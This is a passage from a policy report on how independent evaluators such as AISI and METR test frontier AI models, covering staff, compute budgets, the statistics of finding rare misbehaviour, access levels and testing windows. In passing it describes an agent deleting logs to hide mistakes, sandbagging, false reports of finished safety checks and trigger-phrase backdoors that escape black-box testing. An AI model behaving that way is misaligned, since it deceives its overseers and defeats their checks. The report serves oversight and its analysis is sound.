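Secondments, in which one organisation lends staff to another, are quicker than hiring. US agencies can borrow people from universities, some nonprofits and each other, and AISI also takes secondees. But borrowed staff leave, often just as they have become useful. A secondee from a developer also has a conflict of interest, because the developer may still control their salary and career. An evaluator can avoid this problem by lending its own employee to a developer, as METR did with Anthropic. This also gives the evaluator more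 knowledge of the developer's internal systems, although the developer still decides what the employee can see.

Fellowships bring in people at the start of their careers, before they have a developer's salary to give up. The proposed NIST Foundation could run a large programme. Some fellows would probably stay, and those who left would understand how government testing works. But a fellowship of a year or two is a poor way to find someone who can lead a difficult evaluation, and experienced staff have to train each new group.

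Contractors can start quickly and charge market rates, which avoids civil service pay limits. They suit specialised or occasional work, such as building a test for one kind of cyberattack. But the evaluator may come to rely on work it cannot check, sometimes from firms that also sell to developers. METR's decision to give its best infrastructure contractors permanent jobs suggests that the most important systems need permanent staff.

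Cooling-off rules address the conflicts of interest that arise when staff move between evaluators and developers. They can bar an evaluator's staff from joining a company they have tested for a fixed period, or bar a new recruit from testing a former employer. Without such rules, an official might treat a company leniently in the hope of a job there, or bring it its competitors' secrets. But the rules also make recruitment harder. Someone who accepts a third of a developer's salary for two years may do so only because they can return to a developer afterwards, and skills in this field go out of date quickly. An evaluator can soften the rule by paying people during the waiting period, or by banning only work on the former employer's models.

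Share ownership needs a stricter rule. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver, but a nonprofit has to write its own rule. If a body's decision could delay a product and move a company's share price, nobody who owns shares in that company or a competitor should take part in the decision. Recruits from developers would have to sell their shares or stay out of those cases, and in a small team, recusing them could leave too few people who understand the model.

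## Working out how much compute an assessment needs

Even a well-staffed evaluator can test a model only as thoroughly as its compute budget allows. The cost depends on how many tasks the evaluator sets, how many times the model attempts each one, and how many tokens it uses per attempt. When models only answered questions, a test could contain thousands of them, but the model usually made one short attempt at each. An agent may work on one task for hours, and every command it types and file it reads adds to the cost.

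Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one large academic evaluation, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, at about $40,000. This covered 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), at about $1.84 a run, with one attempt at each task. But agents are inconsistent, so one attempt is a poor guide to their performance. In one customer-service test, an agent's success rate was 60% on single attempts but 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Giving every agent on the leaderboard eight attempts at each task would cost about $320,000.

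Dropping most of the questions from a question-and-answer benchmark can cut the compute it needs by a factor of 100 to 200 and leave the ranking of models nearly unchanged. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long run with its own random variation.

### How the token budget changes the result

AISI and the security company Irregular tested frontier models on some of their private cybersecurity tasks, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both let the models summarise their earlier work so that long attempts would fit in their working memory. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

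Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took about twice as many extra tokens as the last. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of improvement, the next five points would take about another 50 million tokens per attempt.

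Single attempts were fairly cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while attempts at a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates.

Small samples are a bigger problem in longer tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack three times, and its performance was still improving at the token limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint later succeeded in six of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second.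 The intervals overlap so much that this test alone cannot show the newer checkpoint was better, although it also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had not.

In July 2026 AISI warned that tests with small compute budgets can understate risk. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that could do a full day's expert hacking, the requirement would apply to the same model only if it were tested with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite in May took a human 12 hours. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted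 the danger that such results could distort decisions about releasing models.

AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap to track progress. A fixed budget makes old and new models comparable, and without a cap the best models solve so much of the suite that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Readers of these estimates need to check which budget AISI used.

Larger compute budgets do not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget exceeded what other evaluators typically use.

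| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

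The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems. On AISI's own short cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. An evaluator should raise the budget until the score levels off before treating that score as the most the model can do, though not every test needs a huge budget.

Long tasks need the most compute. AISI's July research found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. This matters for autonomy approvals because companies have the most to gain from leaving agents alone on long tasks. The $10 that AISI spent on average in March bought at most 50 million tokens, so a billion tokens would cost at least $200 at those prices.

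### Searching for rare behaviour

A large token budget helps show what a model can do. An autonomy approval also depends on how often the model does something it shouldn't, and measuring that takes many runs.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a log to hide a mistake once in 10,000 tasks. In a company whose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, this would happen about ten times a day. But an evaluator that ran 100 tests would have only a 1% chance of seeing it. According to Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, evaluators typically run a test a few dozen or a hundred times.

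A short calculation gives the number of runs an evaluator needs. Let p be the rate of the behaviour, here 1 in 10,000. The chance that a single run does not show it is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs all fail to show it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the chance of missing it every time must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

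Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small, so the number of runs is about 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 30,000 runs, and the exact answer is 29,956.

If each run costs $5, the search costs $150,000 for one behaviour in one setting. The $5 is an assumption, but it lies between the leaderboard's $1.84 and AISI's $10.

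| Rate of the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $5 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 million |

The rule also works in reverse. If an evaluator sees no cases in n runs, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. METR found no deliberate underperformance in the 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it checked, so it could rule out only rates above about 3.7%. This assumes that the 81 were a random sample and that staff would have recognised every case.

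Real searches usually need more runs than the rule gives. If a monitor detects the behaviour only half the time, the evaluator needs 60,000 runs. One sighting is also too little to estimate the behaviour's rate precisely, since one case in 30,000 runs is consistent with a rate anywhere between about 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 1.2 million. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. An agent that behaves well when fixing small bugs may behave differently when it has a deadline or access to passwords.

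An evaluator can check the same 30,000 transcripts for several kinds of misbehaviour, so each additional behaviour adds only the cost of looking for it. But each additional setting needs a new set of runs, so testing 20 settings would cost $3 million, and a new checkpoint might mean repeating all of them. If each run were a week-long task costing $200 or more, testing one setting would cost at least $6 million.

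Capability tests are much cheaper. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's cyber suite would cost about $3,600 at an average of $10 a run. An evaluator might therefore have ample money to test whether a model can hack a company but far too little to test whether it will misbehave once in 10,000 tasks.

AISI has released a free tool that avoids some wasted compute by ending a test once further runs would barely change the estimate. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without changing the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks of mathematics, science and writing, where runs are typically much shorter than in agent tests. The tool is also designed to collect more data when the success rate is below 1%, so it offers little help with rare behaviour.

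A better way to save runs is to test the model in situations where it is more likely to misbehave. If the behaviour occurs once in 100 runs in those situations, 300 runs are usually enough to find it. The evaluator then has to estimate how often such situations arise in real use, which may require the developer's records.

Low success rates also matter for misuse. Irregular points out that if an attack works in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to pay about $100 for a success. An evaluator that reported only "1% success" would make the model sound much safer than it is.

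### How much compute each side has

IFP's $84 million budget for the US centre includes about $5.7 million a year for compute, equal to 8% of spending on staff and overhead.

That would pay for 38 searches for a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at $150,000 each. If the centre tested ten models a year, it could search fewer than four settings per model, with nothing left for its other tests. The same share of the centre's $15 million for fiscal 2026 would be about $1 million, enough for six searches. Excluding the loan that makes up part of the $15 million, the share would be about $680,000, enough for four. IFP's allowance looks reasonable for capability tests but too small for a body that has to rule on autonomy. A committee could check the 8% against a list of the models, settings and runs it expects the centre to cover, starting from the spreadsheet published with IFP's estimate.

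The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to British public supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion. This is a large advantage over other evaluators, but the £1.5 billion covers the national facilities as a whole, not just AISI's share. Legislators would learn more from how many chip-hours AISI can use in a year and how quickly it can get them when a new model arrives.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the main evaluators but the least clear supply of compute. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its strategy for obtaining compute is unclear and that the EU AI Act gives no clear guidance. They add that renting from commercial cloud companies could be a security problem when tests involve sensitive data. The office does have some means of running models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined joint tests by government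 AI institutes and cite the office as an example of a body that ran tests others had designed.

METR does not say on its website how much the free tokens it receives from developers are worth. It uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Developers have by far the most compute. They own or rent the machines that serve their models to customers, and they run tests at cost instead of paying the price they charge others. A $150,000 search is a small expense for them. OpenAI spent that much on research and development about every six minutes in the first half of 2025. The main drawback is that chips running tests cannot serve customers or train the next model.

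### Why public supercomputers are not enough

A supercomputer can run a model only if it has the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, because anyone who copied them would have the model. So an evaluator's software sends prompts to machines the developer controls, which run the model and send back the answers.

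AISI can still use public machines to host the simulated company networks that a model attacks, run the software that scores the results, and support its own research. These machines can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, including those from DeepSeek and Qwen. But they cannot run closed models, so AISI would need OpenAI's agreement to run a large test of OpenAI's newest model even if it had access to every public supercomputer in Britain.

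For most tests of closed models, evaluators will need time on the developer's machines. A developer could in principle install its weights on a secure government machine instead, but the government would need enough suitable chips, and engineers who could make the model run as it does at the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that deeper access of this kind can give attackers new ways in and raises concerns about intellectual property.

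### Four ways to get runs on a closed model

Paying the normal price keeps the relationship simple, because the evaluator receives no gift and the developer earns money from the tests. But the developer still sets the price and can close the account. Testing before release also needs a private agreement, because developers do not normally sell access to unreleased models. Prices vary widely between models. Hugging Face reports that Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator that pays for every token is under pressure to set low token budgets, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

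Free credits remove that pressure but make the evaluator dependent on the developer's goodwill. Adan and colleagues count a resource as fully under an evaluator's control only if the provider cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, so a company's credits count only in part, while a donor's grant counts in full. In their study of twelve African AI evaluation projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the compute or other resources never had more than partial independence. Those projects were very different from frontier safety tests, but METR's free tokens put it in a similar position.

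METR's dependence on tokens from AI companies matters more for larger tests. At AISI's average price, the 385 runs that METR screened for cheating in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation would have cost about $3,900, which METR could easily pay. A search of 30,000 runs would cost $300,000, roughly a year's salary for one researcher. METR could reduce its dependence by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each company and keeping enough cash to finish an evaluation if a company stopped supplying them, though neither step would replace the tokens it uses in everyday research.

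A legal duty to supply compute would protect the evaluator better. A law could require each frontier developer to provide a set amount of compute for official tests, free or at cost, and forbid it to reduce the supply because of an unwelcome finding. Setting the amount in runs or tokens would protect the evaluator from price rises, but it would have to grow as agents took on longer tasks. The law would also need to guarantee a minimum speed, or a developer could supply the tokens too late to be useful. Developers would reasonably want a limit on the total and a way to challenge wasteful requests. Of the four arrangements, this one best suits a body with binding authority, because a developer waiting for a decision could not bargain over the supply.

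The evaluator could instead check runs that the developer carries out. This is the cheapest way to reach 30,000 runs, and the evaluator can keep some control by designing the tests and fixing the number of runs in advance. But the developer is producing evidence about its own product, so the evaluator must be able to detect missing or altered results.

Random checks can catch widespread tampering but will probably miss a few altered transcripts. By the rule of three, reading 300 randomly chosen transcripts gives about a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of the full set. If the agent misbehaved in three of the 30,000 runs and the developer altered only those transcripts, a random sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including any of them. Repeating 300 of the runs would do no better, because behaviour that rare would probably not appear again.

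A better approach is for the developer's systems to send the evaluator each transcript as soon as its run finishes, before anyone at the company has read it. The evaluator can then run its own monitor over all 30,000. Reading a transcript once takes far fewer tokens than producing it, because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. The monitor can run on the evaluator's own machines, so AISI's supercomputers would help with this part of testing a closed model.

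## Obtaining access that the developer controls

A large token budget is of little use to an evaluator that cannot access the right model or knows too little about it to interpret its answers. AISI and METR have no legal power to make a developer show them anything.

### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. The paper is partly a response to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

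At the most basic level of access, called black-box, the evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. The developer can also provide reasoning traces, several checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can let the evaluator switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. These extras help the evaluator tell whether a model is unable to do something or only refuses to.

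Grey-box access gives the evaluator a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator can see how likely the model was to choose each possible next token, change how it chooses, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives a full view, including the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. The evaluator can check the activations for signs that the model is lying or hiding an ability.

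Access to token probabilities can save evaluators a lot of compute. Suppose a model, asked whether it has finished a safety check, falsely answers "yes" once in 10,000 times. An evaluator that sees only the answers needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching one false "yes", while one that sees the probabilities might learn the rate from a single query. This works best for short, direct answers, because a model can go wrong in too many ways during a long agent task for a single probability to cover.

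The developer can also share four kinds of information: what the model was trained on, how customers or staff will use it, how it performed in the developer's own tests, and what safeguards surround it. How much the developer shares determines whether the evaluator can check its claims or has to trust them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI assured METR that its findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's own results. This and similar assurances made METR more confident in its evaluation, but METR would have needed the full internal reports and transcripts to verify them.

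Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. The last column of the table follows from what each level leaves out.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with the extras above | Basic facts about training and use, more detail on safeguards | The model has the dangerous abilities that the tests revealed | Whether it has others that the tests missed |
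| AL2 | Grey-box | Also how the developer ran its own tests and configured the model | A firmer estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards hold | Whether it has hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in its answers |
| AL3 | White-box | Also full test reports, training data breakdowns and rules on staff access | Whether the developer's reported results stand up | Whether the company follows its own rules from day to day |

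An evaluator needs little access to show that a model is dangerous. A black-box test in which a model carries out a cyberattack is enough to show that it has that ability. A finding that a model is safe is less reliable when the evaluator had less access, so a legislator who reads that an evaluator "found no evidence" of an ability needs to know which level of access the evaluator had.

More of one kind of access does not fully make up for a lack of another. A developer might train a model, by accident or design, to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. An evaluator that can only send prompts would probably never type that phrase, however much it had read about the training data.

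All three levels assume at least 20 working days, which evaluators rarely get. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with its two checkpoints, reasoning traces and checklist, was close to AL1 in other respects. Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires, though this is their interpretation of a vague text. They also relied on public information about past evaluations. They think AL2 is feasible for developers because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably address any that remain.

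The paper describes AL3 as more experimental and leaves the choice of level to companies, but suggests that AL3 might suit models with large jumps in ability when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. Deployment would often depend on the evaluation if the evaluator had binding authority. Yet as of January 2026, according to the paper, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

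### METR's pilot with four companies

The three levels describe testing a particular model, usually one close to release. But an autonomy approval may involve a model that the company never releases. METR's pilot, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, was designed for that case. It assessed companies rather than models, and its timing did not depend on any release.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including raw reasoning traces. They also shared non-public information on what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. The companies could not veto the public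 report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR offered two concessions in return. The first was that a company could leave at any time before it approved the use of its information, apparently even after reading its private report, and METR would not disclose that the company had taken part. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others dropped out.

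The second was the right to redact or anonymise non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without notice.

In the report, METR admits that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this influenced the pilot. That reliance was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slow to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims because it judged them neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

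Any careful author drops claims that are weak and irrelevant, so readers may have lost little from the omissions. But METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, and outsiders can't check whether it did. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss for a legislator, who may need to know which company's safeguards are weakest. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

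METR sometimes criticises a company that has given it access. In May 2026, after seeing non-public material, it published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and had significant problems with its analytical rigour. Anthropic kept working with METR, which evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company that September. This is reassuring, but it is one case, and Anthropic is unusually keen on outside assessment.

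METR had tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026, and it lists a second risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. Its homepage features an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which concerns how much AI is speeding up research at that company. If that was the whole exercise, it covered fewer companies and a narrower subject than the pilot. METR has since proposed that developers, who can still decline, work with it on three subjects: how fast AI is accelerating their research, whether their models are misaligned, and whether their internal agents could do serious harm without being caught.

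### When another government decides

AISI has more money and technical staff than any other independent evaluator of frontier models, but in September 2026 it lost early access to some American models. Early that month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

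On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior US official said it was made because the companies were American and the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing such models with partners.

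The second reason is partly persuasive, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could help attackers as well as testers, and each additional organisation with early access is another place from which the model could leak. But a US review need not exclude Britain, since AISI could test a model at the same time as US agencies, or after them, if the developer left enough time before release.

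The administration reversed its position less than three weeks later. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with AISI (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

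*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, counting from the Politico report. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 32 days, because Anthropic had released the model without AISI's tests by 9 September. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as restored, but warned that AISI could no longer take it for granted. They want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as setting standards for British testing firms. That would make AISI more resilient, but would not replace its checks on unreleased models.

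US testers depend on voluntary agreements too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs with the US centre in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar arrangements, and the centre said it had updated the two older ones (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). But American developers have strong reasons to stay on good terms with their own government. Anthropic appears to have withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI without being legally ordered to.

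### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should start hosting such assessments now, and that the assessments should focus on how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the developers' models are aligned.

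The main benefit of embedding evaluators in a company is that they can see how it works in practice. Suppose a manager wants to merge a coding agent's changes without human review. An outside evaluator can test how often the agent writes harmful code, but an embedded evaluator can also find out which systems the agent can change, whether the monitoring software covers all of them, and whether anyone reads its alerts at weekends. If an answer is surprising, the embedded evaluator can ask an engineer about it the same day instead of sending more questions to the company's lawyers.

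Embedding can also be safer for the developer than remote access, because sensitive records stay on the developer's machines and the developer can control what visitors take away.

Evaluators have carried out few embedded assessments so far. METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026, which Charnock and colleagues call the first of its kind, involved one person for three weeks and covered only some of the company's monitoring systems. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

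Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously because a company's agents and safeguards change quickly. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers. A developer that refused a request for more access would have to explain why.

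Continuous assessment would take a large share of an evaluator's staff. If an evaluator placed two people at each of four developers, so that they could check each other's work and cover absences, it would need eight people. That is about 30% of METR's technical staff, between 23% and 40% of all posts at CAISSI, and less than 8% of AISI's technical staff. Two people per developer would still be too few to cover everything that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and the rest of the team would have to keep testing models from outside. The developer also has to spend time supervising visitors, finding documents and answering questions.

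A less visible drawback is the risk of capture, in which overseers gradually come to see things as the company does. Embedded evaluators would work beside the people they assess, depend on them for explanations and perhaps hope to join them. METR's admission about its pilot shows that evaluators feel some of this pressure even without sharing an office. Nuclear and banking regulators, which have long placed staff on site, face it too.

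Some of the paper's proposals would help, such as cooling-off periods and letting the evaluator keep editorial control of its reports. An evaluator could also rotate its embedded staff and have colleagues who have never worked at the company write the final judgement. But with rotation, each newcomer needs time to learn the company's systems.

### Voluntary agreements or a legal right

Voluntary agreements have given evaluators some of their deepest access so far. No law required the four companies to show METR their best internal models, or Anthropic to let a METR researcher work on its systems. Such agreements are also easy to change as evaluators learn what they need. Goodwill matters too, because an engineer who wants an assessment to succeed will point out things the evaluator did not know to ask about.

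A developer that cooperates voluntarily can stop, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide. Even if it never stops, the possibility affects how evaluators behave, as METR found.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act already gives the Commission a legal right to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that fails to provide access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main gap for autonomy approvals is that the Act covers only models on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that an American company used only for its own research in California.

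Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. This guarantees some outside scrutiny, but the developer chooses the auditor, and a compliance audit is different from a test of the model.

Developers have good reasons to be wary of granting broader access. The token probabilities that help an evaluator measure rare behaviour can also reveal details of a model's size and design. White-box access could sometimes help someone reconstruct part of the model. A helpful-only version could assist in a real cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals. An evaluator that works with several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

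These concerns justify strict conditions on access, though not a general refusal. Evaluators can run grey-box and even white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's machines, or work on site. Developers can give them accounts that expire automatically and record every file they open. The security rules that METR published in February 2026 include background checks, approved devices and a request that staff not comment on companies on the basis of non-public information. A smaller nonprofit might struggle to pay for these measures, so a law that gave evaluators more access would also need to fund their security.

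A workable law could make access the default and let the developer object to a particular request on stated security or commercial grounds. A judge or independent official with the right clearance would decide quickly, and might order the test to take place on the developer's premises. The law would have to cover models used only inside the company, and could make it a crime to leak secrets about them. Developers might respond by offering only the legal minimum. Legislators can reduce that risk by leaving room for voluntary arrangements that go further, such as METR's.

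For an autonomy approval, the most useful rule would bar the developer from removing the human check until the evaluator has had the access it needs. Delay would then hurt the developer more than the evaluator. The rule would need an exception for evaluators that were slow or made unreasonable requests. Otherwise, an evaluator could block a decision by asking for more access.

A national law would still not protect AISI's access from another government. If Britain required OpenAI to submit its models before release and the US forbade this, OpenAI would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. Such a ban is realistic. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but it would lose the use of the model and still not know what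 the model could do. To secure AISI's access, Britain would also need an agreement with the US that set a maximum delay for American reviews and guaranteed AISI time to test before release.

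## Planning for short testing windows

An evaluator with good access to a model still needs time to use it. The EU's Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most test methods and serious risks, and AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent evaluations, says substantially new systems often need at least 20. In early 2026, AISI had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or 15% of that minimum.

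The 20-day figure comes from the judgement of people in the field, not from an experiment. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators helped write the standard that would give them more time.

### How long evaluators have had

The table counts weekdays from the first day of testing to the last, including both and ignoring public holidays.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Documented window | Weekdays | Share of 20 |
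|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 10 July to 1 August | 17 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | 25% at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November | 9 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
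| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length not stated | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 | 15% |

The figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the two Claude Opus models come from a list of testing windows in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with Claude's help and spot-checked it. It quotes developers' system cards (the safety reports they publish with new models) and evaluators' reports. But miclchen asks readers to check the originals, and a legislator should do so before quoting one of these figures.

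None of the documented testing windows reached 20 days, and the typical one was about six days. These windows may not be representative, because many evaluators and developers never publish the length of a test. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI provided but not how long METR had. The table also has no figures for Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested before its release in September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A committee can ask the companies and evaluators for the first and last day of testing on each model.

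Short windows are not new. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Different ways of counting can make the same window look longer or shorter. METR says its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, which is roughly the time until it published. The table's count of nine weekdays ends when METR sent OpenAI its preliminary findings, the last point at which they could easily have affected the release. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks.

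### A schedule for 20 days and for three

The following schedule is an illustration. It assumes four evaluators who already have a set of tests and enough compute to run them.

| Step | With 20 working days | With three working days |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: check accounts, tools and reasoning traces | Days 1–2 | Morning of day 1 |
| Elicitation: try different prompts, tools and token budgets | Days 3–6 | None; reuse settings from an earlier model |
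| Main runs | Days 7–10 | Afternoon of day 1 and all of day 2 |
| Reading transcripts | Days 11–13 | Day 2 and morning of day 3 |
| Repeats and follow-up tests | Days 14–16 | None |
| Writing, internal review and the developer's fact-check | Days 17–20 | Afternoon of day 3, with no review |

Elicitation drops out of the schedule because each round depends on the results of the last. The team changes a setting, runs some tests overnight, reads the results the next morning and decides what to try next. Four days allow about four rounds. Without those rounds, the team cannot find out whether the model would have done much better with a different tool or a larger token budget.

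A short window also leaves no time to repeat tests, so the team cannot tell a weak model from a broken test. Even developers run broken tests. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and corrected its scores on a medical benchmark on 22 September because it had set up the test wrongly. An evaluator with a three-day window would have submitted its findings long before noticing such an error.

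Reading transcripts is hard to speed up. METR's two manual checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered 27 and 81 transcripts. At half an hour each, reading all 108 would take one person 54 hours, or nearly seven working days. Under the short schedule, the four evaluators have six person-days for reading, if they do nothing else.

More staff would help only up to a point. Four people working for 20 days do 80 person-days of work. Doing that work in three days would take 27 people, which is METR's entire technical staff, and they would still have to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

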